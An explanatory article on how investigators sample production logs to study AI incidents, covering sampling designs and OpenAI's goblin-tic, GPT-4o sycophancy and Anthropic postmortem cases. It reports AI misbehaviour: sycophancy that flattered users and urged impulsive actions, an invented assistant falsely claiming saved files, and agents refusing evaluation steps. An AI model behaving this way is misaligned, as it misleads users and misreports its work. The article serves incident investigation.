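# How Conversations Are Sampled from Production Logs to Investigate AI Incidents

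## How an incident prompt set is drawn from production logs

A company that deploys an AI model, as a chatbot or as an agent that carries out tasks on its own, usually stores a record of what the model did. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide largely from the UK AI Security Institute, says logs include the model's inputs and outputs, the responses of outside tools, and metadata such as timestamps and error codes. Production logs are logs from a model in real use, by customers or inside the company that built it.

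When a deployed model misbehaves, for example by flattering users or deleting files it was told to leave alone, engineers search the production logs for the cause. They cannot study every conversation closely, so they work from a selection of conversations, called the incident prompt set, that represents the failure.

Some investigators look for the cause in the text. They read the failing conversations, look for what they have in common, and rerun some of them with one thing changed. Others use interpretability, the study of a model's internal computation. They rerun the model on each prompt, record the numbers its components pass to one another, and use these to estimate how much each component or connection contributed to the failing output (its attribution score). They propose the highest-scoring parts, commonly after averaging scores over all the prompts, as the circuit, the subset of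 the model that carries out the behaviour. To test it, they switch off everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the behaviour remains (the circuit's faithfulness).

Several distinct processes, or mechanisms, can produce the same visible failure. An investigator can find a mechanism only if some conversation in the set triggers it, so the choice of conversations limits which mechanisms the analysis can reveal.

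### From log to prompt set

A conversation usually enters the prompt set only if the company stored it, something flagged it as a possible failure, staff are allowed to read it, and a person or program then selected it. Any of these steps can exclude every example of a particular failure mechanism.

Investigators can sample only conversations that are still stored, so the sampling frame is smaller than the full traffic. By default, OpenAI records prompts and responses from its API (the interface that other companies' software uses to call its models) in abuse monitoring logs and keeps them for up to 30 days. Customers with special approval can choose Zero Data Retention, which keeps their text out of those logs. For consumer chats, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* says that a chat is removed from the company's storage within 30 days after a user deletes it.

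These gaps are unlikely to be random. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes the organisations the company works with as handling financial records, health data and confidential business plans. If a failure arises mainly when a model works through long medical files, the customers who see it most may be those whose conversations were not kept.

Retention periods also affect the sample, because flagged conversations can be kept longer than the rest. A flag is any mark that singles out a conversation for attention, such as a user's complaint, a classifier's verdict or a keyword match. Anthropic keeps consumer chats for up to two years if its safety systems flag them as violations, and it keeps the data attached to a thumbs-down or a bug report for five years. For business customers who previously had zero retention, Anthropic's *Data retention practices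 for Covered Models* introduced a 30-day log for its most capable models in June 2026. After 30 days the system deletes everything except the rare conversations that it flagged or that the company must legally keep. An investigator who opens that log six weeks after a failure began will find almost no ordinary conversations from the early days to compare with the flagged ones.

Investigators rely on flags even when the whole log is intact, since failures are rare and reading is slow. The flag's recall, the share of true failures it catches, therefore matters. User ratings and reports are weak flags. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) describes ratings as "missing not at random" because whether a conversation gets rated depends on how good or bad it was, which is what the analyst wants to estimate. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted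 Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) found that the measured prevalence of forbidden content on the image-sharing platform Pinterest correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports. They also note that some people don't report harmful content because they went looking for it. Although Pinterest posts differ from chatbot conversations, a user who likes a model's bad answer has just as little reason to complain.

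Keyword flags can miss cases that don't contain the chosen words. Dubois and colleagues wanted to know why agents had scored unexpectedly low on a set of hacking exercises. In some of the poor runs, they saw agents declining key steps as too dangerous, so they wrote a scanner (any automated method for detecting a pattern in logs) to search for the strings "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". It found a few cases, but a manual check showed that models refused in varied language, especially across model generations, and that some plain refusals contained none of the obvious words. A prompt set built from the matches would have over-represented models that used the searched words when refusing.

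Investigators also need permission to read the logs. Anthropic states that by default none of its staff can read the conversations in its 30-day log. A small group of approved reviewers can read them through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag. OpenAI is testing a stricter arrangement for zero-retention customers, in which its staff receive an alert's category and severity but never the flagged text. The customer may choose to share more. An interpretability investigation cannot work from the category and severity alone, because it needs the text to run the model on. Where staff may read only what a classifier has flagged, they will not see failures that the classifier does not recognise.

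### Ways of choosing

Investigators then choose a sample from the remaining conversations. Sampling designs differ in the inclusion probability, the chance that a given conversation enters the sample. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) builds on the standard definition of a probability sample from survey statistics, in which every unit has a known, nonzero chance of selection.

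In a simple random sample, every conversation in the frame has the same probability of being included, which is n/N if the investigator draws n of the N conversations. The investigator does not have to guess in advance where the failure occurs, but most of the conversations they read will not contain it.

For a stratified sample, the investigator divides the frame into groups by length, language, product or model version, then draws from each group at a rate she sets. The inclusion probabilities differ between groups, but she knows them because she set the rates. Dubois and colleagues recommend this method for small but important categories. For example, if mental-health crises make up 5% of conversations but matter greatly to the assessment, they advise sampling them at a higher rate.

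*RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built from real long-running conversations, concerns user messages that a model can answer properly only if it remembers earlier ones. It draws one group of 1,227 messages from the traffic without regard to whether they need memory, and a second group of 373 by searching 11,581 further messages for ones that do. It computes every rate that describes the traffic on the first group alone, uses the second for questions that require many messages that need memory, and records which group each message came from. An incident investigator who mixes ordinary and targeted samples needs the same record to know what each percentage in her findings is a percentage of.

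A filtered sample contains only flagged conversations. Even if conversations are drawn at random from the flagged group, unflagged ones have no chance of being included, and the probability that a given conversation was flagged is generally unknown. Real traffic mostly reaches human graders this way, through "a complaint, a flag, or a reviewer's attention," as Kawano and colleagues put it. They add that such a process is usually not a probability sample.

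Hand-picked cases are chosen by judgement, usually because they are striking, and have no known inclusion probability. One vivid conversation is enough to prove that a failure can happen, and reading odd cases is how people come up with hypotheses. Dubois and colleagues suggest looking at runs that barely passed or barely failed, and at successes that took suspiciously few steps. But a set of twenty striking conversations cannot be used to estimate how common each failure mechanism is, and the conversations may well share a mechanism because that mechanism produces striking text.

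Each of these designs also needs a comparison set of conversations without the failure. Suppose that 60 of 100 failing conversations involve computer code. That is a lead if code appears in 10% of ordinary traffic, but not if it appears in 60%. The comparison set has to come from the same sampling frame and period as the failing conversations. Otherwise, a difference between the two sets may reflect a product launch or a retention rule rather than the failure.

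Even a proper comparison can mislead if the investigator tries enough of them, because the strongest of many candidate patterns may be strong by chance. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) addresses this problem with a procedure called JANUS. It first fixes a list of yes/no properties, such as whether the input is long, then compares a model's error rate on examples with and without each property before reporting a pattern. On samples from two public benchmarks, a rival tool called SliceLine picked out groups with high error rates, while JANUS confirmed no pattern among the properties tested. SliceLine's groups may have been noise, or the list may have left out the property that mattered. In simulations with no real pattern, JANUS reported more false patterns than a standard statistical correction did, depending on its settings.

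### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up. An assistant that can save files has 10 million conversations in a month, and in 20,000 of them it falsely tells the user that it has saved a file. Three mechanisms lead to this false claim. In mechanism A, the saving tool returns an error and the model ignores it. In mechanism B, the model never calls the tool, which happens mostly with backup copies. In mechanism C, which occurs in long conversations, the model mistakes an earlier save for the current one, so the user finds a file in the right place with old contents.

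Users report 10% of A failures, because the file is missing when they look for it. They report 1% of B failures, since few people open a backup, and none of C.

| Mechanism | Failures | Share of failures | Reports | Share of reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: error ignored | 18,000 | 90% | 1,800 | 99.1% |
| B: tool never called | 1,600 | 8% | 16 | 0.9% |
| C: stale file | 400 | 2% | 0 | 0% |
| All | 20,000 | 100% | 1,816 | 100% |

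If one conversation in 500 fails, a reviewer who reads conversations at random needs to read about 50,000 to collect 100 failures. At two minutes each, that takes nearly 1,700 hours.

Do the 100 failures include all three mechanisms? If a mechanism accounts for a share p of the failures, one random draw misses it with probability 1 − p, and n independent draws all miss it with probability

(1 − p)^n.

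The chance that the prompt set contains no cases of B is 0.92^100, or about 0.02%, which is negligible. For C, the stale-file failure, it is 0.98^100, or about 13%. Reducing that risk to 5% would take about 150 failures, and therefore about 75,000 conversations.

If she draws 100 of the user reports instead to save effort, she has about a 40% chance of missing B, which appears in 16 of the 1,816 reports. Her chance of missing C is 100% because it appears in none of them (p = 0, so the formula gives 1 for every n). Reading all 1,816 reports would not change this, and neither would having ten times as many users who report in the same pattern.

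The damage can go unnoticed. After the investigator finds mechanism A and the engineers repair it, reports on the complaints dashboard drop 99%, from 1,816 to 16, but 2,000 false claims a month remain in the traffic.

Suppose she stratifies by length instead, and that 200,000 of the conversations are long, 1,000 of these fail, and all 400 stale-file cases are among those failures. C then makes up 40% of the failures in long conversations. A random sample of 50 of those failures would contain about 20 examples of C on average, and the probability of missing it entirely would be 0.6^50, less than one in a hundred billion. She would need to read about 10,000 long conversations to find 50 failures, a fifth as many as she read to find 100 failures without stratifying. The gain depends on guessing a variable that is related to C. If she had stratified by language, and C were equally common in every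 language, a sample of 50 failures from any one language would still miss C more than a third of the time.

Dobi and colleagues report that labelling with a language model cost them less than a tenth as much as human review, at comparable quality. When failures are rare, however, false positives make up a large share of what the labeller marks. They calculate that if one item in a thousand is a true violation and the labeller wrongly marks one in a thousand of the others, about half of the marked items are mistakes. With the same false-positive rate and a recall of 90%, the scanner would mark 18,000 true failures and nearly 10,000 harmless conversations in the invented log. An investigator who drew 100 of these and treated them all as failures would be looking for a common cause in a set where more than a third of the conversations contained no failure.

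A scanner could also reach exactly 90% recall by catching every case of A and none of B or C. Dubois and colleagues advise sampling and reviewing the conversations a scanner did not mark, to measure what it misses. In the invented log, the nearly 10 million unmarked conversations would contain only 2,000 failures, so this check would also be a search for something very rare.

### When a sample turns up nothing

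Investigators who read 300 random conversations and see no failure often need to know how common the failure could still be. If its true rate is p, the chance of missing it in all 300 is (1 − p)^300. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives just under 1%. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failure in 300 conversations would be less than 5%, so the investigators can put the rate below about 1% with 95% confidence.

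In general the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Doctors call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) credited the formula to Hanley, gave it for n above 30, and urged surgeons to use it when reporting series of operations with no complications.

One per cent is a loose bound when the traffic is large. In a log of 10 million conversations, it allows up to 100,000 failures. In the invented example, where the true rate is 0.2%, an investigator who read 300 random conversations would see no failures about 55% of the time, although 20,000 conversations had gone wrong. The draws also have to be independent, because 300 conversations from a single customer's account are much closer to one observation than to 300.

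The bound applies only to the set of records that was sampled. If 300 random user reports include no stale file, stale files make up less than 1% of reports, but the sample puts no limit on their share of failures. Drug regulators face the same difficulty with side effects that doctors and patients report voluntarily. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance explicitly advises against using the rate of these reports to state how frequent a side effect is, and emphasises applying the rule of three to the patients under study. The article notes that this can give paradoxical results, with a reaction nobody observed in the trials assigned a higher frequency than it really has. A cautious regulator may tolerate that error, but an incident team deciding which of two suspected failures to investigate should treat 3/n only as an upper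 limit.

### Weighting the sample back to the traffic

A stratified sample can find rare failure mechanisms because it overrepresents them, so its proportions don't match those in production. If an investigator collects 50 failures from long conversations and 50 from all the others, about 20 of the 100 will be stale-file cases. If she then reports that stale files cause 20% of all failures, her figure will be about ten times the true share.

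Survey statisticians solved this long ago. The classical source is Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*. To estimate a total over the whole population, divide each sampled value by its inclusion probability and add up the results:

estimated total = sum over the sample of yᵢ / πᵢ,

where yᵢ is 1 if conversation i shows the failure in question and 0 if not, and πᵢ is its inclusion probability. A conversation that had one chance in 20 of selection stands for 20 like it.

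In the invented log she read 10,000 of the 200,000 long conversations, so π is 1/20 there. To find 50 failures among the other 9.8 million conversations she had to read about 25,800 of them, so π is about 1/380 there. The 20 stale-file cases, all from long conversations, represent 20 × 20 = 400 failures. The whole sample represents 50 × 20 + 50 × 380 = 20,000 failures, so the share of C comes out at the correct 2%, and she has 20 examples of it to study.

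Pinterest's system weights each piece of content individually instead of using fixed groups. Dobi and colleagues set the weight to C^ν × (s^γ + ε), where C is the number of views, s is a risk score from an existing safety model, and ν, γ and ε are settings. The probability of drawing an item is proportional to its weight, and the estimator later divides by that probability. The risk score affects how often an item enters the sample, but not whether it counts as a violation. The small constant ε keeps every item's probability above zero, including content that the safety model never scored. For chat logs, one could drop the view count and use the score from any flag plus a floor. A filter that used to exclude conversations would then only make them less likely to be drawn.

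The drawback of this design is noisy estimates. If the risk score fails to detect a mechanism, conversations involving it are rarely sampled, and each one that is sampled gets a very large weight, so a single draw can shift the estimate sharply. Dobi and colleagues track an effective sample size for this reason. In their simulations, the trade-off was good with γ between 0.5 and 2 and became much worse beyond that.

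Applying the same correction to user reports requires knowing the reporting rates. The invented log supplies them, so 1,800 reports divided by 0.10 gives 18,000 cases of A, and 16 divided by 0.01 gives 1,600 of B. Investigators don't have these rates in practice, and even in the example C has no reports to divide. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* tries a related method, post-stratification, which groups similar conversations, estimates quality within each group, and averages the results by true group size. This can correct a sample with too few long conversations, but not one in which users in long conversations report the missing file and never the stale one.

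Kawano and colleagues measured what happens when analysts treat a non-random sample as random. They used PRISM, a dataset of conversations in which users graded every response, so the true average was known. They drew samples in which responses that users had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as the others, and then computed averages without correcting for this. The correlation between a response's grade and its presence in the sample was only about 0.03. Even so, the bias persisted as the samples grew, so larger samples narrowed the intervals around the wrong value, and the 95% intervals contained the true average much less than 95% of the time. They also stress that analysts cannot check the selection, or any correction for it, from the labels alone.

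Weights let an investigator correctly estimate how common a mechanism is once she has found it, but they do not help her find it. Applying them too early can hide the mechanism, because a weighted average over the whole sample returns the stale-file cases to 2% of the total. She does better to keep the long conversations as a separate prompt set while she looks for the mechanism, and to apply the weights when someone asks how many users it affected.

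## Comparing failures with all traffic: OpenAI's goblin investigation

In November 2025, ChatGPT users complained that the chatbot had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI investigated the model's verbal tics and found that its models kept putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), published on April 29, explains how the company traced the cause. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) collected phrases that users had reported, including "because ovens are filthy little goblins."

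A single goblin in an answer about ovens is hardly a failure, and OpenAI acknowledges that it could even be charming. The problem was how often goblins appeared, which nobody could have measured by reading only the conversations that mentioned them.

### The first count

The complaints about tone led OpenAI to check for specific verbal tics. A safety researcher had come across a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" and asked colleagues to include both words in the check. OpenAI found that after GPT-5.1 launched, ChatGPT used "goblin" 175% more often and "gremlin" 52% more often.

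Users' complaints that the model was too familiar led investigators to the right model, but the words to count came from one employee's own experience. The investigators then compared how often those words appeared in all traffic before and after the launch, which is stronger evidence than anyone's impression. The comparison couldn't identify the cause, because a new model differs from the old one in many ways. A percentage rise also doesn't show how common a word is. For example, a word that goes from 4 uses per million responses to 11 has risen by 175%. OpenAI did not find the prevalence especially alarming at the time.

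### Splitting the traffic by personality

OpenAI published the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* on March 5, 2026. With GPT-5.4, staff and users noticed a bigger rise in goblin mentions than before, and this time the analysts split production traffic by personality.

ChatGPT's personalities are presets that change its tone. OpenAI's help page *Customizing your ChatGPT personality* shows how several presets answer the same message. On a rainy day, ChatGPT offers "a structured menu" of ideas when set to Professional, and calls the weather "permission to cocoon" when set to Quirky. The Nerdy preset came with a system prompt (instructions the model receives before the user's first message) that described "an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and told the model to use language playfully.

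Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses and 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". The comparison with the other presets takes two divisions:

Nerdy: 66.7 / 2.5 = 26.7 times the average rate of mentions per response

All other presets: 33.3 / 97.5 = 0.34 times the average rate

Dividing the first result by the second gives a rate about 78 times as high under Nerdy. Suppose, to put invented quantities on it, that a million responses contained 3,000 goblins. About 2,000 of them would be in 25,000 Nerdy responses, or one for every twelve or thirteen responses. The other 1,000 would be scattered over 975,000 responses. (The figures count mentions, so a response with five goblins in it counts five times.)

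OpenAI reasoned that if the models had picked up an internet fashion, the creatures would have been spread more evenly. Differences in users' interests are also unlikely to be the main cause. Users choose their own preset, and people who pick Nerdy may talk more about fantasy games, which would give a model good reason to mention goblins. But according to PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'*, which reads the numbers off OpenAI's chart, goblin mentions under Nerdy rose by 3,881% between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The interests of Nerdy users probably didn't change enough in a few months to explain a nearly fortyfold increase.

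This was a stratified comparison, and it took little work because the analysts could sort conversations by an existing product setting without having to read them. Like any stratification, it depended on a good guess about which variable to use.

### The same task, with and without the word

The split pointed to the Nerdy preset, which could have produced goblins in two ways. The prompt itself might have led the model to mention them, or the training that taught the model to follow such prompts might have encouraged it to. OpenAI suspected training because the creatures seemed to become more common from one release to the next.

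To check, the team turned from production logs to reinforcement learning records. In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs for a task, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. With help from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the team compared the scores of outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with those of outputs from the same task that contained neither word. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score outputs with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

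The team compared outputs within the same task, so the outputs with and without goblins answered the same request. If it had compared all goblin outputs with all others, the goblin group would have contained more fantasy stories, and the reward might have favoured those stories for reasons unrelated to goblins.

The reward favored the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets, compared with the roughly half expected if it were indifferent to them. OpenAI does not give the number of datasets, but the smallest number that yields 76.2% is 21, with 16 favoring the words. If the datasets were independent, 16 or more out of 21 would favor them by chance about 1.3% of the time, and the same percentage across more datasets would be even less likely by chance. The team had several reward signals to check, which raises the odds that one would look suspicious by accident. But the team had already linked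 the problem to Nerdy from the traffic before looking at the rewards, so it had a reason to suspect Nerdy's reward in advance. The 76.2% figure also reflects only the direction of the preference in each dataset, not its size.

The comparison does not hold style constant. Outputs that mentioned goblins were probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward may have favoured the playfulness. OpenAI's summary, that it had "unknowingly" given particularly high rewards for metaphors with creatures, is therefore slightly stronger than the test supports. This makes little difference to the model's habits, because training reinforces whatever the higher-scoring outputs contain, including words that only accompanied the style.

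### The third of mentions outside Nerdy

The reward explained why the model mentioned goblins under the Nerdy prompt, but not the 33.3% of mentions that came from users with other presets. OpenAI had applied the reward only to outputs produced under the Nerdy prompt.

Some people ask about folklore and fantasy games, so that third alone doesn't prove that the habit had spread. The team therefore tracked mention rates during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. As mentions rose with the prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI concluded that the model had carried the habit from Nerdy training into unrelated conversations.

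OpenAI also proposed that the habit reinforced itself. Some of the outputs that training rewarded for playfulness contained the tic, so the model produced it more often. Developers then reused some of the model's outputs in supervised fine-tuning, a training stage in which a model learns to imitate sample answers, and the next model produced the tic more readily. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin", which fits this account. Training a model without the reward and those examples would test it directly, by showing whether the tic disappears. OpenAI has since removed both from its training, but its account gives no results from a model trained afterwards. GPT-5.5 is not such a model, because its training started before anyone found the cause.

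PC Gamer reports that in production, goblin mentions outside Nerdy rose 737% for Quirky and 265% for Friendly between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but fell for Efficient and Professional. These uneven changes don't match the "nearly the same relative proportion" measured by following a model through training, but the production figures compare released models in the hands of users. Prompts that ask for brisk or formal answers probably also leave less room for metaphors, whatever the model has learned.

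### What a set of Nerdy conversations would have suggested

An investigator in a hurry might have taken her whole incident prompt set from Nerdy conversations, where goblin mentions were 78 times as dense. Every conversation in the set would have opened with the instruction to be playful. She would have blamed the prompt and been unable to test that explanation, because the set had no conversations without the instruction.

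Comparing Nerdy conversations that mention goblins with Nerdy conversations that don't could have shown which topics tend to bring up goblins, such as faulty ovens. It couldn't have shown whether the prompt was responsible, because both groups have the same prompt. Testing that would have required conversations without the prompt.

If her diagnosis were right, withdrawing the preset would fix the problem, and for a while it would have appeared to. OpenAI did retire Nerdy in mid-March, and creature mentions by GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. By the figures above, total mentions would have fallen by about two thirds if Nerdy users had moved to other presets and seen goblins at the usual rate there. But mentions rose again with GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy preset. Employees noticed the creatures as soon as OpenAI began testing that model in Codex, and the company added an instruction not to mention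 them.

OpenAI's published account includes no study of the model's internals. OpenAI traced the goblins to a reward and to training data, which was enough to choose a repair but left open which internal computation produces a goblin. The model might use the same components with and without the Nerdy prompt, or the prompt might activate others. To find out, an interpretability researcher would have to run the model on both kinds of conversation. If she studied only the Nerdy ones, she might find components that respond to the prompt's call for playfulness and build a circuit from them that reproduces the goblins in all of those conversations but fails on a goblin that appeared under the Default preset.

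Leaving Nerdy out can also mislead. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post on the forum LessWrong from about the time of OpenAI's explanation, tried to get five GPT-5 models to mention goblins using a handful of short prompts, ten runs each, with no Nerdy setting. When asked what they would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure, the models mentioned goblins in 2 of 50 runs without a system prompt and in none of 50 with Codex's system prompt, which forbids talk of goblins. The post took these results as evidence against the idea that the goblins were a by-product of training on human feedback, since such a by-product would be expected to appear in these tests.

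With no goblins in ten runs, the true rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. The choice of prompts is a larger problem. The post reports a test that prompted each model for a favourite word beginning with "g" and ending with "n". GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" in 8 of 10 runs, GPT-5.4 in 3, and GPT-5.5 in none. In production, GPT-5.4 used the creature words more than its predecessors, and GPT-5.5 used them more than GPT-5.4. The test ranked the models in the wrong order because the prompt steered them towards the word, while the habit under investigation was bringing up goblins uninvited. One commenter under the post had asked for a wry sense of humour in ChatGPT's settings, and reported a thread with goblins or tiny hats in every other turn. Arena, a site where people compare models, plotted creature words from its own traffic, and the post acknowledged that plot as evidence that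 the phenomenon was real.

### What the word list missed

All of these counts cover only two words. OpenAI identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tic words later, when it searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. The 175% and the 66.7% therefore describe only goblins. If the other creatures were distributed across presets as goblins were, leaving them out made the counts smaller but didn't distort the comparison. If raccoons, say, were more common outside Nerdy, the habit had spread further than the goblin count suggested.

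A search for any list of animal names would miss some cases, such as "Tragic little digital swamp creature," one of the phrases that Mother Jones collected. All four of the magazine's examples contain the word "little", so a search for that word would have caught them, but also an enormous number of harmless sentences.

Frogs posed the opposite problem, because most of the frogs in the data turned out to be legitimate. False matches waste a reader's time and also weaken the measured pattern. Suppose the analysts had added "frog" to the search, and that it was as common as "goblin" but all of its uses were innocent and spread evenly over the traffic. Nerdy would then have accounted for 2.5% of the frogs and 66.7% of the goblins, or 34.6% of the two together. The relative rate would have fallen from 78 to about 21, which is still conspicuous, but a weaker pattern could have disappeared.

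### A population of crashes

The goblin investigation could split traffic by an existing preset, but in another OpenAI investigation, engineers had to create the dividing variable themselves. *Core dump epidemiology* (Bronson, 2026) describes crashes in Rockset, a data service that ChatGPT uses to search conversations and connected files. The engineers first studied a few core dumps, which are snapshots of a program's state when it crashes. They spent days on a single one, but found strong evidence against every explanation they considered. Text searches of the logs missed some crashes and wrongly matched others. The team then had ChatGPT write a script that examined every core dump from the previous year and labelled each by how the program's memory had gone wrong.

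Two unrelated faults were causing crashes at the same time. The crashes with a misaligned stack (the region of memory that tracks which function is running) all came from one region and had a clear start date, and the engineers traced them to a single faulty machine. In the others, the program had jumped to an empty address. These were spread across many regions and came from an 18-year-old bug in GNU libunwind, a library that helps programs recover from errors. The team had earlier ruled out error recovery because some crashes occurred where the program never used it, but all of those crashes came from the faulty machine. It had also ruled out bad hardware because crashes occurred in several regions, but the software bug was causing crashes across those regions. Both kinds of crash happened mostly inside the same function, which had made them look like one problem. Bronson explains this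 as a coincidence: the software bug caused crashes there because Rockset deliberately raises errors in that function when it is overloaded, and the faulty machine was of a type that spends most of its time running that function.

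## User ratings and complaints: two 2025 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

When a chatbot gives a bad answer, the log usually records it like any other, whereas a crashing program can leave a core dump. Companies therefore depend on users to point out bad answers through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, bug reports and public complaints. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT with a fault that users tended to like. In August and September of that year, Anthropic received many complaints about its Claude models, but three separate faults were causing them.

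### The update that users liked

OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them when it should not have. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company could see from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

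OpenAI had tested the update before launch. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of test prompts, generally looked good. They covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, but no test in the launch process tracked sycophancy. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm done by malicious users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test with a small number of users, whose thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns suggested that they liked the new version.

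The only warning came from expert testers, employees who talk to each new model before release. Some said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI decided that the users' approval outweighed these impressions and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The testers relied on hand-picked cases, but they could compare each answer with what a good answer would look like. The A/B test drew on real use but measured only whether people liked what they got. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records a user's first reaction to an answer. If the answer encourages a rash decision, any harm comes later, and few users will go back to change the rating.

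Ratings had also helped cause the fault. The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, which OpenAI noted can favour agreeable responses. In the company's early assessment, this signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The A/B test was therefore a poor check on the training, because a model rewarded for earning thumbs-ups is likely to earn them in a test as well.

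### What a set of complaints would have left out

OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Even if that is true, thumbs-down ratings could still identify only a small share of the conversations where something went wrong.

Investigators are less likely to find a failure that users like if they sample from complaints than if they sample at random. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of a million responses are sycophantic. Users give a thumbs-down to 2% of ordinary responses but only 0.5% of sycophantic ones, because they enjoy sycophancy. The log then contains 19,000 thumbs-downs on ordinary responses and 250 on sycophantic ones, or 1.3% of the total. An investigator who draws 100 thumbs-downs has a 27% chance of seeing no sycophancy, while one who draws 100 responses at random has a 0.6% chance.

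An investigator would do better to sample from the responses that users gave a thumbs-up. If 5% of responses are sycophantic, and users give a thumbs-up to 6% of those and 3% of the rest, then about 9.5% of the responses with a thumbs-up are sycophantic. But few people look for a failure among responses that users liked unless they already suspect flattery.

Many users objected to the GPT-4o update, which is partly why OpenAI reversed it so quickly. Those users had noticed the flattery, but a user whom the model had talked into an impulsive plan may not have noticed anything. A prompt set built from the objections would probably contain a lot of gushing praise and little quiet agreement with bad ideas. If different computations produce these two behaviors, an interpretability researcher using that set would find only the computation that produces the praise.

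A researcher who reruns a reported conversation without ChatGPT's memory of the user may also get a different answer. OpenAI saw cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, although the company had no evidence that it did so broadly.

By August OpenAI had begun to measure sycophancy without relying on users' opinions. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives preliminary results from a random sample of responses in early A/B tests. Compared with the most recent GPT-4o, the main GPT-5 model was sycophantic 69% less often for free users and 75% less often for paying users. A random sample includes flattering answers whether or not the user liked them, so the measurement depends only on how well the grader recognises flattery.

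### How many failures pass without comment

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, tried to measure how often users show that something has gone wrong. They took 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users got free access in exchange for letting researchers publish their conversations. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, labelled each conversation and marked 62,557 as containing a failure. The user gave no overt sign of a problem in 79% of these, the failure was visible in 12%, and 9% were mixed.

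The 79% figure is too high as a measure of how reluctant people are to complain, because in 63% of the conversations the user wrote a single message, and someone who never writes again cannot object in the text. When Potts and Sudhof looked only at longer conversations, the invisible share fell to 50%. That figure is better for an incident team investigating failures that arise in extended use, and it means a search for complaints in the text would miss about half of them. Thumbs-down clicks might reveal some of the rest, but the study looked only at the conversations.

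The labels also need some caution. Two AI annotators, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, agreed on 86% of failure labels when each read the conversation, and on 94% when each read only a short report listing signals such as "user expresses frustration". Potts and Sudhof chose the second method because of its higher agreement. But the two models had helped produce the signals and then read the same report, so some of that agreement came from the method itself. The agreement shows that the labels are consistent, but not that they are correct.

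Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can run the code and see it break. In creative writing, the model more often answered a different request from the one the user had in mind, and neither the user nor the model mentioned it. An investigator who compares complaints with ordinary traffic can therefore find code heavily over-represented among the complaints and wrongly conclude that the fault lies in how the model handles code, when programmers are just more likely to notice the fault.

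Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the single-message prompts to four newer models. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, which is encouraging. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but the set-up almost guaranteed this, because the original users never saw the new answers and could not have complained about them.

### Three faults behind one wave of complaints

In early August 2025, some users began reporting that Claude's answers had got worse. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the company had trouble telling these reports from normal variation in feedback and opened an investigation only in late August, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent. The company found three bugs, all in the infrastructure that runs the models.

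| Fault | What went wrong | Models | Period | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August; fix deployed 4 September | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Corruption | A misconfiguration sometimes gave high probability to words that did not belong | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 28 August (Opus) or 2 September (Sonnet) | No figure published |
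| Compiler | A shortcut for finding the likeliest next words sometimes returned wrong ones | Haiku 3.5; probably Opus 3; possibly Sonnet 4 | From late August; reversed 4 September (Haiku) and 12 September (Opus 3) | No figure published |

The faults produced different symptoms. Corruption could put Thai or Chinese characters into an English answer, or an obvious syntax error into code. The compiler bug could remove the most probable next word from consideration. Its behavior changed with unrelated factors, including whether engineers had turned on debugging tools, and the same prompt might work on one request and fail on the next.

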